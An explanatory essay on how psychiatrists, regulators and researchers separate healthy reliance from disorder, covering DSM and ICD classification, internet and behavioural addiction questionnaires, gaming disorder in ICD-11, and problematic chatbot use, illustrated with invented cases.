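# Where healthy reliance ends and disorder begins, and who decides

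## Reliance, harm and disorder: the ideas needed

Psychiatrists, regulators, courts and technology companies have all tried to say when ordinary reliance becomes harmful. They have drawn such lines for gambling, the internet, video games and, most recently, AI chatbots, which are programs that converse in fluent everyday language. Their lines differ partly because psychiatrists want to know who is ill, while regulators want to know who needs protection from a product. Chatbots make this difference easy to see, since one person may use the same program for work and for company. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites survey findings that roughly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice by 2025.

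Ana, an invented example, is a 27-year-old programmer who uses a chatbot every working day. She asks it about code before reading the documentation or asking a colleague, and she checks its answers before using them. In the evenings she talks to it about a break-up. When the service went down one afternoon, she got little done and felt on edge. Her working habits, at least, are not unusual. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software practitioners, who mostly described a routine that had developed because the tool was useful and said they still verified its output. Fewer reported trouble moderating their use or an emotional attachment. The survey collected kinds of experience and was not designed to measure how common each one is.

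An observer can make four separate judgments about Ana. How much she relies on the chatbot is a factual question about how often she opens it, what she uses it for, and how a day without it goes. Whether this reliance is bad for her depends on what she gains and loses by it, and on what she would otherwise do with her evenings. Whether she has a disorder depends on the rules of a medical classification. Whether anyone, such as a friend, her doctor or the company that runs the chatbot, should step in depends on all of this, and also on whether she would agree to the help, whether that help works, and what gives that person or company any right to interfere.

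Relying on something, being harmed by it, having a disorder and needing someone to step in are separate matters, and none of them by itself establishes the next. A short-sighted man who cannot read or drive without glasses relies on them more completely than Ana relies on any software, and they do him only good. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, makes the same point about people who need insulin, oxygen or blood pressure medicine. Harm can also occur without a disorder. If Ana's programming skills fade for lack of practice, or if she stops ringing her friends, she is worse off but not necessarily ill. A woman grieving for her father suffers badly, but psychiatrists do not ordinarily count her grief as a disorder. A disorder does not always bring visible harm either. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of psychiatric classification, describes a patient with schizophrenia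 who hears commands from God yet functions well and feels no distress. People can also step in without a diagnosis, as a bank does when it rings a customer about a suspicious transfer.

### What the words mean

Reliance means regularly depending on something to do a task or to cope with one, and it can be good or bad. Dependence is reliance strong enough that losing the thing causes distress or difficulty. Ana's bad afternoon suggests she might be dependent in this sense. Dependence can also be harmless. De Souza Santos and colleagues call it "not inherently problematic", though they add that people who hand work to a system may lose some of their skill at it. Young adults who answered the questionnaire behind *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) attributed dependence on chatbots to chronic use, efficiency and delegation. Efficiency and delegation are reasons for using any tool,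 so we can't tell what, if anything, is wrong just because a person calls herself dependent.

Addiction is a pattern of impaired control over a behaviour that continues despite serious harm to the person. Dependence means that the body has adapted to a drug, so that stopping suddenly brings withdrawal symptoms, and it is a normal response to many medicines. Psychiatrists once confused the two, and patients were harmed as a result. From 1987 the American diagnostic manual called addiction "substance dependence", a choice that O'Brien, Volkow and Li (2006) described as a serious mistake in *What's in a Word?* Nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes dependent, but about 8% or fewer of the patients who take them long-term for pain become addicted, according to *Drug dependence is not addiction—and it matters* (Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman, 2021). Cocaine, by contrast, causes severe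 craving without visible physical withdrawal. The same paper describes a review of the records of 520 American veterans whose doctors had entered codes for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7% showed clear signs of an opioid use disorder, and nearly a fifth showed no sign of addiction and were simply taking opioids for chronic pain.

Researchers who study technology often prefer a more cautious term, problematic use, which doesn't imply that the person is ill. Suh and colleagues apply it to people who struggle to control their use of conversational AI and whose lives suffer elsewhere as a result. They distinguish it from reliance, which computer scientists usually study as whether people accept a system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A person can have either problem without the other. A programmer who pastes in faulty code without reading it trusts the system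 too much, but may have no trouble closing it at the end of the day. Ana might still be awake at two in the morning, unable to end the conversation, even though she checks every line.

### The two lists of disorders

A disorder here means a condition that a recognised medical classification lists as an illness. The two most important classifications are the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all of medicine, and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which covers only mental disorders. WHO member states adopted the eleventh edition of the ICD, ICD-11, in 2019. The latest version of the DSM is a 2022 revision of its fifth edition, DSM-5. Nosology means both the practice of classifying diseases and the rules for what a classification includes.

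Anyone may propose a change to the American manual. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, most proposals must include reasons, data on validity, reliability and clinical usefulness, and a description of the harm the change might do. A steering committee of experts reviews the proposals and invites public comment on those with enough evidence. The association's Board of Trustees then makes the final decision.

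A diagnostic entry has effects well outside the consulting room. American billing systems often use ICD codes, so a code can help determine whether an insurer pays for treatment. Epidemiologists and health officials count patients by the same codes, so errors like those in the veterans' records can distort addiction figures. A label may help a person get treatment, but Szalavitz and colleagues report that in the United States a wrong one can lead to stigma, the loss of needed medication and even criminal consequences. They also report that many states require clinicians to notify child welfare authorities of babies whose mothers take methadone or buprenorphine, medicines that cut deaths from opioid addiction by half or more. A diagnosis can also change how people see themselves. In *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), one writing from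 experience as a patient and the other as a psychiatrist, describe it as a potential intervention in a person's identity.

### How homosexuality left the manual

The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a sexual deviation. Psychiatrists had based this view largely on patients who sought treatment, and some theorists had studied prisoners. But as Drescher recounts in *Out of DSM* (2015), Alfred Kinsey's surveys of thousands of people who were not patients showed that homosexuality was far more common than psychiatrists supposed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men.

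American psychiatrists mostly ignored this work until activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. Gay speakers then explained on panels what the diagnosis did to them. One of them, the psychiatrist John Fryer, appeared in disguise in 1972 because he feared losing his career. Meanwhile, the association's committee on classification had to work out what a mental disorder was. Robert Spitzer, who led the review, concluded that nearly all the conditions in the manual regularly caused distress or a general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality did not. In December 1973 the trustees voted to remove it from the manual. Psychoanalysts who objected forced a referendum, in which 58% of some 10,000 voting members upheld the decision.

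Opponents have said ever since that a vote cannot settle a scientific question. Drescher answers that the opponents themselves petitioned for the referendum, and that members voted on whether to back the trustees' decision and the scientific process behind it. Still, the evidence had been in print for years without effect. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, find that no single discovery prompted the change and that the protests started the professional debate. The people with the label had no new data, but they got the profession to look at the data it already had and testified to the harm the label itself caused.

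The distress test can mistake the effects of other people's contempt for a disorder. This problem appeared at once, when the association replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with one for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. The new diagnosis gave conversion therapy a medical justification, and critics asked whether people unhappy about their race or height were mentally ill too. The association removed the last version of this diagnosis in 1987, and the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its own list in 1990. Someone who talks to a chatbot may likewise be miserable about the habit only because other people despise it.

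### What makes a condition a disorder

The third edition of the DSM (1980) was the first to formally define mental disorder. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) traces the six versions since. The current version defines a mental disorder as a syndrome (a set of symptoms that occur together) marked by "clinically significant disturbance in an individual's cognition, emotion regulation, or behavior". The disturbance must reflect a dysfunction in the psychological, biological or developmental processes that underlie mental functioning. A mental disorder "usually" comes with significant distress or disability. The definition excludes expectable or culturally approved responses to a common stress or loss. It also excludes deviant behaviour and conflicts between the individual and society, unless they result from a dysfunction in the person.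 For example, a son does not have a disorder just because his parents fight with him over his gaming.

"Clinically significant" sets a minimum severity. Since 1994, most individual diagnoses have required marked distress or trouble functioning in social life, work or another important area, because the editors wanted to screen out harmless conditions. But the psychiatrist Assen Jablensky argued in 2005 that clinicians' assessments of this requirement have low or modest reliability, so they miss some cases and wrongly include others. The word "usually" is also disputed because it allows a disorder that harms nobody. Biturajac and Jurjako (2022) wanted harm restored as a requirement, partly to protect people who merely depart from social norms, whereas Amoretti and Lalumera (2019) thought it belonged in the criteria for particular disorders and not in the general definition. The American Psychiatric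 Association is now considering a related change. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a committee's proposals to make daily functioning and quality of life part of a complete diagnosis.

The manual never defines "dysfunction", and one critic, Alfonso Troisi, called the result circular: a disorder shows that there is a dysfunction, and the dysfunction is what makes it a disorder. Jerome Wakefield, a professor of social work, had tried to fill this gap in two papers of 1992. On his account a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, and a condition must meet two requirements to be one:

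- It causes the person some harm, or deprives them of some benefit, by the standards of their own culture. Wakefield treats this as a value judgment.
- It results from the failure of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning the effect for which natural selection preserved that mechanism, as it preserved the heart because it pumps blood. This he treats as a question of fact.

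Reading disorder and illiteracy show how the requirements work together. Both do harm in a society that runs on writing, but only in reading disorder has an internal mechanism failed; an illiterate person may just never have been taught to read. Ana is a harder case. Suppose she begins to lose sleep and friends because of her evening conversations. Most people around her would call that harm. Yet her wish for company after a break-up may be working as it evolved to work, even though a machine now answers it. Someone who thinks she has a disorder would have to show that another mechanism has failed, presumably the one that lets people stop doing what they have decided to stop, and that she isn't merely facing an unusually strong pull.

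The psychologists William Follette and Arthur Houts objected that "function" is itself a value concept. They argued that saying what a mechanism is for assumes some end state the organism ought to tend toward, so the supposedly factual half of the account contains a hidden judgment about how people should be. Wakefield replied in 1999 that a mechanism's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it, which is a matter of history and requires no such end state. This works as a definition but helps much less with diagnosis, because the evolutionary history of capacities such as self-control is not settled, and people may fill the gaps with their own idea of normal conduct. Wakefield conceded that analysing a concept rarely settles disputes at its boundary. Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino had suggested in 1995 that the manuals stop sorting disorders from non-disorders and instead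 list the well-validated conditions that currently call for professional help. That would be more practical, but it would merge the question of whether Ana is ill with the question of whether someone should step in.

### Any five of nine

Clinicians diagnose each disorder using a list of criteria and a threshold in the DSM, rather than a general definition. For borderline personality disorder, a pattern of impulsiveness, unstable moods and unstable relationships, a patient must meet at least five of nine criteria. There are 256 combinations that qualify, and two patients who each meet five criteria can have as few as one in common. *Underlying Dimensions of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Triantafyllou, Konstantakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports 136 different combinations among 252 patients, with no more than six people sharing any one of them.

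The threshold for major depression is again five of nine criteria, for at least two weeks, but one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest, which leaves 227 combinations. Several criteria also cover opposite symptoms, so sleeping too little and sleeping too much meet the same criterion. Two patients can therefore both have major depression without sharing a single symptom. One may have low mood, insomnia, weight loss, guilt and suicidal thoughts, while the other has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a day, moves slowly, feels exhausted and cannot concentrate. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) cites a study that found 170 of the 227 combinations among 1,566 outpatients, and another that counted most such opposites separately and found 1,030 different profiles in 3,703 people.

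Different symptoms could still be signs of one underlying condition. *Borderline personality disorder diagnosis in a new key* offers some support for this. Its average personality profiles, calculated from five, seven, eight and nine of the borderline criteria, were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.98 where 1 is perfect. But each calculation started with the most common criteria, so the longer lists contained the shorter ones, and that overlap alone would produce much of the similarity.

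The cut-off, the score at which a person counts as a case, often has less justification than its precision suggests. In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab repeats Spitzer's explanation for requiring five symptoms of depression: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Doctors choose thresholds for high blood pressure to reduce heart disease, but Aftab writes that the DSM's thresholds do not clearly optimise anything. Where a threshold is set matters because, by one estimate from the World Health Organization, the share of a population with a psychiatric disorder changes several-fold depending on whether mild cases count.

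Researchers have since applied this design to gaming, smartphones and chatbots, with items such as preoccupation, a need for more and more of the activity, and using it to escape a low mood. A keen chess player would meet the first two and might well meet the third, so it matters a lot which items a checklist contains and whether any of them concern harm.

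## Internet addiction and the addictions of everyday life

In March 1995 Ivan Goldberg, a psychiatrist in Manhattan, announced a new illness called Internet Addiction Disorder and a mailing list for people who had it. He was making fun of the DSM, whose fourth edition had appeared the year before. *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg*, a Spanish web page with a copy of the message, lists seven criteria, of which a person had to meet three within twelve months. They were the manual's criteria for substance dependence with "Internet" in place of the drug, such as needing more and more time online, failing to cut down, and giving up social occasions. The jokes included counting time spent trying out new web browsers as time lost to the habit, and listing as symptoms dreams about the internet and, as Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997) reported, "voluntary or involuntary" typing movements.

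Some readers took the joke seriously, including people who thought they had the disorder and professionals ready to treat it. *Internet addiction* (OReilly, 1996), an article in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, described an American psychologist who had set up a Centre for Online Addiction. Goldberg thought the word "addiction" was misplaced. In the Daily Bruin (1998), a Californian student newspaper, he called the internet "about as addictive as work" and said that workaholics were "simply working to avoid the other problems in their lives". Twenty years later, psychologists were still arguing about whether someone who overdoes an activity to cope should count as an addict.

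### Young's eight questions

The psychologist with the treatment centre was Kimberly Young, and she was entirely serious. She thought that pathological gambling was the closest existing diagnosis, because gamblers lose control without taking any drug. In a study that she presented in 1996 and published in 1998, she took the DSM's ten criteria for pathological gambling, dropped two that did not seem to apply, and turned the rest into eight yes-or-no questions:

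- Are you preoccupied with the internet, thinking about your last session or looking forward to the next?
- Do you need to spend more and more time online to feel satisfied?
- Have you repeatedly tried and failed to control, cut back or stop your use?
- Do you feel restless, moody, depressed or irritable when you try to cut down?
- Do you stay online longer than you intended?
- Have you risked losing a relationship, a job or an opportunity because of the internet?
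- Have you lied to family members, a therapist or others about how much you use it?
- Do you go online to escape from problems or to relieve a bad mood?

Young classed anyone who answered yes to five or more questions as dependent. The gambling diagnosis also required five, but out of ten, so she considered her cut-off slightly stricter. Of the 496 people in her study, 396 met it. They spent about 38 hours a week online for pleasure or personal purposes, compared with about five hours for the rest.

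Those figures cannot show how common the problem was, because Young recruited people through advertisements and online postings, which attract those who already worry about their internet use. *More on Internet addiction*, a 1998 commentary, made this objection and added that 52% of the people Young interviewed were in recovery programmes for other addictions and 54% had a history of depression.

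The questions could also count someone as addicted when nothing had gone wrong in his life. A student in 1997 whose girlfriend has moved abroad might look forward all day to their online chats, want them to last longer, stay online longer than he meant to, become moody when he has to ration the chats, and go online to cheer himself up. He would answer yes to five questions, enough to count as addicted. Keith Beard and Eve Wolf noticed the problem in 2001 and proposed requiring all of the first five criteria, plus at least one of the last three. The student would then no longer count, because he has never tried and failed to stop.

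Other clinicians dropped the word "addiction". In 2003 Nathan Shapira and colleagues proposed criteria for "problematic internet use". These required an irresistible pull to go online or regularly staying on longer than planned, marked distress or impairment as a result, and no other disorder that better explained the behaviour. The Hospitalist's *Time to log off*, which sets out criteria under the same name, warns that clinicians who start from the model of drugs or gambling may reach premature conclusions and overlook other treatable conditions. Yet studies of internet addiction still commonly use Young's questionnaire, and the condition has no established diagnostic criteria, according to a 2023 review, *Impairments of Sociocognitive Functions in Individuals with Behavioral Addictions*.

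### A questionnaire for anything

Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, wanted one set of criteria for every addiction, whether or not it involves a drug. His 2005 "components model" has six parts. The table below lists them with questions about gardening, chosen here because few people worry about it.

| Component | Meaning | The question for gardeners |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour | Do you spend a lot of time thinking about your garden? |
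| Mood modification | It gives a buzz, or a sense of escape or numbness | Do you garden to forget your problems? |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Do you want to garden more and more? |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad on stopping or cutting down | Are you restless when you can't get outside? |
| Conflict | It clashes with relationships, work or the person's own wishes | Has gardening harmed your work or your family life? |
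| Relapse | The person falls back into old patterns after trying to change | Have you tried to garden less and failed? |

A retired man with an allotment might well say yes to the first four questions. Whether that makes him an addict depends on the cut-off. Cecilie Andreassen and colleagues in Bergen, who published a six-item Facebook scale of this kind in 2012, described two ways of scoring it. The strict rule requires a score of at least 3 out of 5 on all six items, while the lenient rule requires it on at least four. The retired man would count as addicted under the lenient rule but not under the strict one.

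In *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'* (2019), Griffiths rejects the lenient reading of his model. He has always required all six components, and in 2005 he wrote that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it". His definition of salience includes craving and a decline in social behaviour, so merely thinking about an activity would not satisfy it. He blames questionnaire designers for leaving the harm out of their wording. He had already conceded in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017) that low cut-offs have probably inflated the prevalence figures in most published studies. This defence preserves the model but casts doubt on much of the research that uses it, including scales he helped to write. A 2025 study of two social media scales goes further, as its title shows: *Salience and tolerance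 are not indicators of problematic social media use*.

### How an assumption confirms itself

The psychiatrist Isaac Marks wrote about "non-chemical addictions" in 1990, but the idea gained most of its momentum in 2013, when DSM-5 moved gambling into the same chapter as drugs and alcohol. Researchers published 2,563 papers on behavioural addictions that year, according to Loscalzo, Giannini and Rice (2022) in *Obsessive-Compulsive Related Disorders*. They proposed addictions to studying, tanning, selfies, Tinder and being in love, among many others. Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015) warned in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* that the usual method of identifying such addictions would produce an unlimited list.

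They called this method the confirmatory approach. Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*, a later chapter that Billieux co-wrote, lay it out in three steps:

1. Researchers notice people who do a great deal of something, some of whom seem to lose control of it or to miss it badly, and assume that these people have an addiction.
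2. They take the criteria for substance use disorders, replace the drug with the activity, and build a questionnaire from the result.
3. They give the questionnaire to a sample, identify cases, and check whether high scorers also have traits that often accompany drug addiction, such as impulsivity. If so, they conclude that the condition deserves clinical attention.

The researchers never test the assumption they started with. Some of the supporting correlations are also nearly guaranteed. People who say they use Facebook to forget their problems will tend to report more problems, because the question already asked about problems.

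In *Argentine tango*, Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney (2013) began with one dancer who seemed to meet the criteria for dependence, then surveyed the wider tango community using two sets of addiction criteria. About 45% of the dancers qualified as dependent by the DSM's criteria for substances and about 7% by the other set, and the dancers reported far more benefit than harm. Adapting substance criteria to other behaviours can also change what they mean. Tolerance in a drinker means that the same amount of alcohol has less effect, but one version for mobile phones counted the need to replace a handset with a newer model as tolerance. Flayelle and colleagues criticise a scale for addiction to mukhbang, broadcasts in which a host eats very large meals. In the study that validated it, 43% of participants did not watch daily and another 42% watched for less than an hour a day, so few of them could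 plausibly have had the problem.

Billieux and colleagues argue that researchers should start instead with the psychological processes that keep a behaviour going, such as how people handle emotions and what they get from the activity. Flayelle and colleagues describe a young woman who could not control her phone use and whose work and relationships suffered for it. On a checklist she looked like a phone addict, but she was calling and messaging her boyfriend for reassurance whenever she became acutely distressed, and she had an insecure style of attachment and a low opinion of herself. Treatment aimed at the phone would not have addressed these problems, whereas therapy for her dependent way of relating to people would have. Another patient met almost all the borrowed criteria for sex addiction because of his use of online pornography, but most of his anxiety and depression had come first,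 and he was avoiding memories of childhood abuse. He improved with cognitive behavioural therapy and work on those memories. These two cases show that a checklist can miss the problems behind a behaviour, though not how often it misleads clinicians.

### The commentaries

Alexander Blaszczynski (2015), a gambling researcher, largely agreed. He wrote in his commentary that rewording old criteria and then looking for correlates fell far short of accepted standards for classifying illness. He wanted researchers to rule out simpler explanations first, including a person's circumstances, depression and an impulsive personality.

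Brevers and Noel (2015), in *On functional and compulsive aspects of reinforcement pathologies*, accepted the criticism but worried that it might be incomplete. They distinguished people who overdo something because it still serves a purpose, such as dulling anxiety, from people who continue compulsively when it no longer brings any benefit. The clearest evidence for compulsion comes from animals. After several weeks of dosing themselves with cocaine, 15–20% of rats kept pressing the lever even when it delivered electric shocks instead of the drug. Compulsion is harder to measure in humans. About half of pathological gamblers do poorly on a test of stopping an action already under way, so two people with the same diagnosis may have quite different problems. Brevers and Noel thought that most people with addictions probably act for reasons, but that a sizeable minority need help to repair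 disturbed learning. A psychologist who looks only for the purpose of a behaviour could miss that minority.

Griffiths defended the confirmatory approach. He argued that there is little point in calling different conditions addictions unless they share core features, and he suspected that his critics could use their method to classify almost any behaviour as a non-addiction. Shared features justify a shared name, but they do not show that someone with a high score is ill.

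### Addicted to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) tested how easily the method finds addicts by applying it to spending time with friends, which nobody considers a disease. They reworded items from four scales of Facebook and social media use, including the Bergen scale, to produce 37 items such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". They gave the questionnaire to 807 people recruited through 11 British universities.

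The questionnaire performed well by customary standards. When 313 of the participants answered it again four weeks later, the correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. Scores also rose with hours spent with friends and with some kinds of risk-taking, which is the sort of evidence offered for the validity of real scales. The lenient rule, which required a 3 or higher on at least 19 items, classified 558 people (69%) as addicts, while the strict rule, which required a 3 or higher on every item, classified five.

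A score of 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so people could be classed as addicts largely by having no opinion, which accounts for much of the 69%. Participants leaned towards agreeing that they thought about friends a lot and used their company against boredom, with an average of 3.34 out of 5, but leaned towards disagreeing that friends disrupted their sleep, work or family life, with an average of 2.37. A rule that required disruption would have caught far fewer people, which is a point in favour of better questionnaires. Not every parody finds widespread addiction. Calvo and colleagues, who studied players of Star Wars card and miniature games in 2018, could not class even the regular players as addicted.

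### A definition with exits

Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and Schimmenti (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, writing with seven others, proposed a definition that leaves out tolerance, withdrawal and preoccupation. It has two requirements. The behaviour must directly cause significant functional impairment or distress, and it must persist over time. Even then, it does not count as an addiction if any of these applies:

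- An underlying disorder, such as depression or an impulse-control disorder, explains it better.
- The impairment comes from an activity that the person willingly chooses despite its possible harm, as an elite athlete does.
- It is a period of intense involvement that takes time and attention from the rest of life without significant impairment or distress.
- It is a way of coping.

Ana, the programmer who talks to a chatbot in the evenings about her break-up, currently meets neither requirement, since her work and friendships are intact and the conversations are recent. Suppose that eight months later she is still talking to it, now until three in the morning most nights. She has been warned at work for lateness, has stopped seeing her friends, and has deleted her account three times and reopened it each time. She would then meet both requirements, and whether she has a disorder would depend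 on the exclusions.

The warning Ana received at work rules out harmless enthusiasm. Depression is harder to judge. If it came before the late nights and explains them, her doctor should treat the depression rather than diagnose an addiction, but if months of lost sleep and isolation brought it on, the exclusion does not apply. After eight months, Ana may be unable to say which came first. She chose to start the conversations, but as Griffiths objected, nearly everyone who drinks also chose to start. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Addiction Open Definition 2.0*, replied that a behaviour stops being a willing choice once the person has lost control of it. Ana's three deleted accounts suggest that she has lost control. If she had weighed the harm and decided that she preferred the chatbot's company, the exclusion for willing choices would apply. Billieux and colleagues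 also recommend judging each child individually, to see whether the child cannot stop or has made a choice that makes sense to them.

The remaining exclusion is coping. Ana began the conversations to get over a break-up, so the original wording excludes her, however much they have harmed her since. Barna Konkolÿ Thege pointed out that people who use drugs to cope can still be diagnosed with a drug problem, and asked why behavioural addictions should be different. Billieux and colleagues agreed and rewrote the exclusion the same year. It now covers only "a temporary coping strategy as an expected response to common stressors or losses". The definition does not say how long "temporary" can last, but eight months of worsening trouble is hard to call temporary, so under the new wording Ana probably does have a behavioural addiction.

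### People the exclusions turn away

Ana's case shows what worried the critics. Under the first version, a clinician would have had to tell a woman who was losing her friends and perhaps her job that she had no addiction because she was sad when she started. Griffiths argued that if clinicians applied the same exclusions to drinkers and drug users, very few would count as addicted, since many drink or take drugs to cope or have an underlying condition such as depression. In *Criteria for the establishment of a new behavioural addiction*, Gullo, Wood and Saunders (2022) say that identifying new behavioural addictions benefits public health, provided that intervention helps.

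Some people whom the definition excludes can still get help. A patient whose depression explains her habits can be treated for depression, which may suit her better. People with no other diagnosis are most at risk of going without help, particularly where an insurer requires a diagnostic code before it will pay. Clinicians could treat the impairment itself, but only in a health system that pays for help without a named illness. The definition also leaves room for some new conditions. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* uses it to separate ordinary daydreaming from a kind that damages people's daily functioning and relationships.

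The number of people who need such a diagnosis depends partly on how long their troubles last. *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, a 2015 study led by Thege, followed adults for five years and found that excessive exercise, shopping, gaming, online chatting and sexual behaviour were fairly short-lived for most people who reported them. This suggests caution about labelling someone after a single bad year. But recovery does not show that the condition was never real, since Brevers and Noel note that most people who become dependent on drugs also recover without professional help. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review from August 2026, reports that researchers still lack rigorous long-term data on how stable these problems are and how much they impair people.

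## Gaming disorder in the World Health Organization's classification

Apart from gambling, playing video games is the only activity that the World Health Organization (WHO) lists by name as an addictive behaviour. Researchers were concerned about excessive play by 1983, when Soper and Miller wrote about "junk-time junkies" in a school counselling journal. In the 1990s, other researchers applied the DSM's gambling criteria to games, much as Kimberly Young did with the internet. The American Psychiatric Association published an official definition of the disorder for further research in 2013, and WHO adopted a different one as a diagnosis in 2019.

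### Nine criteria or three features

The American association placed "internet gaming disorder" in Section III of DSM-5, which holds conditions that need further study before the association accepts them as diagnoses. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, list its nine criteria, of which a person must meet at least five within a year:

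- preoccupation with games
- withdrawal symptoms when unable to play
- tolerance, meaning a need to spend more and more time playing
- failed attempts to control the playing
- loss of interest in earlier hobbies and entertainment
- continued excessive play despite knowing that it causes problems
- deceiving family members, therapists or others about the amount of play
- playing to escape or relieve a negative mood
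- jeopardising or losing an important relationship, a job, or an educational or career opportunity because of games

The pattern must also cause significant impairment or distress. Seven of the nine criteria have counterparts in Young's eight questions about the internet, so the association stayed close to the borrowed design that Billieux and colleagues criticised in 2015.

WHO's definition in ICD-11 is shorter and covers games played offline as well as online. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three features:

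- impaired control over gaming
- increasing priority given to gaming, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities
- continuing to play, or playing more, despite negative consequences

A clinician must find all three, as *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* points out. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, friendships, study, work or another important area. It should normally have lasted at least twelve months, though a clinician may accept less if the person meets every other requirement and the symptoms are severe. Neither definition specifies a number of hours.

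ICD-11 also has a lesser category, hazardous gaming, for play that raises the risk of harm to the player or to other people. World Of Taxonomy's *Hazardous gaming*, an online copy of the entry, lists possible sources of the risk, including time spent gaming, neglect of other things, and dangerous behaviour that goes with gaming. Clinicians may use the category for someone who needs a health professional's attention and advice but does not have gaming disorder.

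### A player who meets one definition

Leon, a hypothetical 20-year-old student, plays an online strategy game with the same four friends for about four hours most evenings. He thinks about tactics during lectures. He wants longer matches than he did a year ago, and he has given up the guitar and football. He often plays to relieve a bad mood, and when exams keep him from playing, he feels miserable for days.

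Leon meets five DSM-5 criteria: preoccupation, tolerance, loss of interests, escape and withdrawal. If a clinician judges that his wretched days amount to significant distress, he has internet gaming disorder. A questionnaire that only adds up symptoms would count him as having the disorder without assessing his distress.

He does not have gaming disorder under ICD-11. He cuts back every exam season because he has decided to, so his control is not impaired. His marks and friendships are intact, so he is not continuing to play despite clear harm. Either point would be enough to rule out the diagnosis, however unhappy he is without the game.

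Suppose Leon then takes a job driving a delivery van at six in the morning but still plays matches until two. He has had no accident and could stop earlier if he chose to. A doctor might now record hazardous gaming and talk to him about sleep and driving without diagnosing a mental disorder.

In theory, a player could also meet the ICD-11 definition but not the DSM-5 one. Someone who cannot stop, has dropped everything else and keeps playing while failing his course has all three ICD-11 features, but he might meet only four of the nine DSM-5 criteria. Such people seem to be rare. In *Clinical Characteristics of Diagnosis for Internet Gaming Disorder*, psychologists and psychiatrists interviewed children and adolescents in a South Korean clinical cohort, along with their caregivers, and applied both definitions. Of the 188 participants, 73 met the DSM-5 criteria and 12 met the ICD-11 criteria,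 according to *Unraveling the Complexity of Internet Addiction*, a review of this and four other studies. All 12 were among the 73.

The 12 also had more depression, conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder (a pattern of anger and defiance) than those who met only the DSM-5 criteria. According to the review, this suggests that ICD-11 identifies the severe cases. The finding is equally consistent with ICD-11 identifying young people with other disorders, for whom gaming is one symptom among several.

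### How WHO made the decision

WHO held yearly expert meetings from 2014, in Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul. *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, 2018) counts 66 participants from 25 countries, among them psychiatrists, psychologists, epidemiologists and family doctors. The meetings began with the excessive use of the internet, computers, smartphones and similar devices. Saunders, Hao and colleagues (2017), who had all contributed to the meetings, report in *Gaming disorder* that the experts agreed almost unanimously that games worried them most. The experts decided to define disorders by what a person does online, not by the device. They left tolerance and withdrawal out of the definition because researchers had not yet shown that either was a coherent and common feature of gaming.

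By 2016 the public draft of ICD-11 contained an entry for gaming disorder. WHO released the finished text in June 2018, the World Health Assembly adopted it on 25 May 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. Each country chooses when to start using a new edition, and the choice has become a national dispute in South Korea. WHO justifies the entry by citing reviews of the evidence, a consensus of experts from different disciplines and regions, and clinics in many parts of the world that were already treating people with gaming problems.

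The ICD has no equivalent to Section III of the American manual, where conditions can be listed provisionally while research continues. WHO's experts therefore had to choose between a full diagnosis and none, and critics who only thought the evidence was immature had to oppose the entry outright.

### Pressure from governments, interest from industry

Chivers (2021), a British science writer, reported that Geoffrey Reed, the psychologist who served as WHO's senior project officer for ICD-11, told a colleague in a 2016 email that WHO was "under enormous pressure, especially from Asian countries" to include gaming disorder. WHO declined to comment at short notice. Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at the Oxford Internet Institute, had asked WHO for any further evidence behind the decision. He received an email stating that it was "challenging, if not impossible" to document the rationale for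 each decision through WHO channels.

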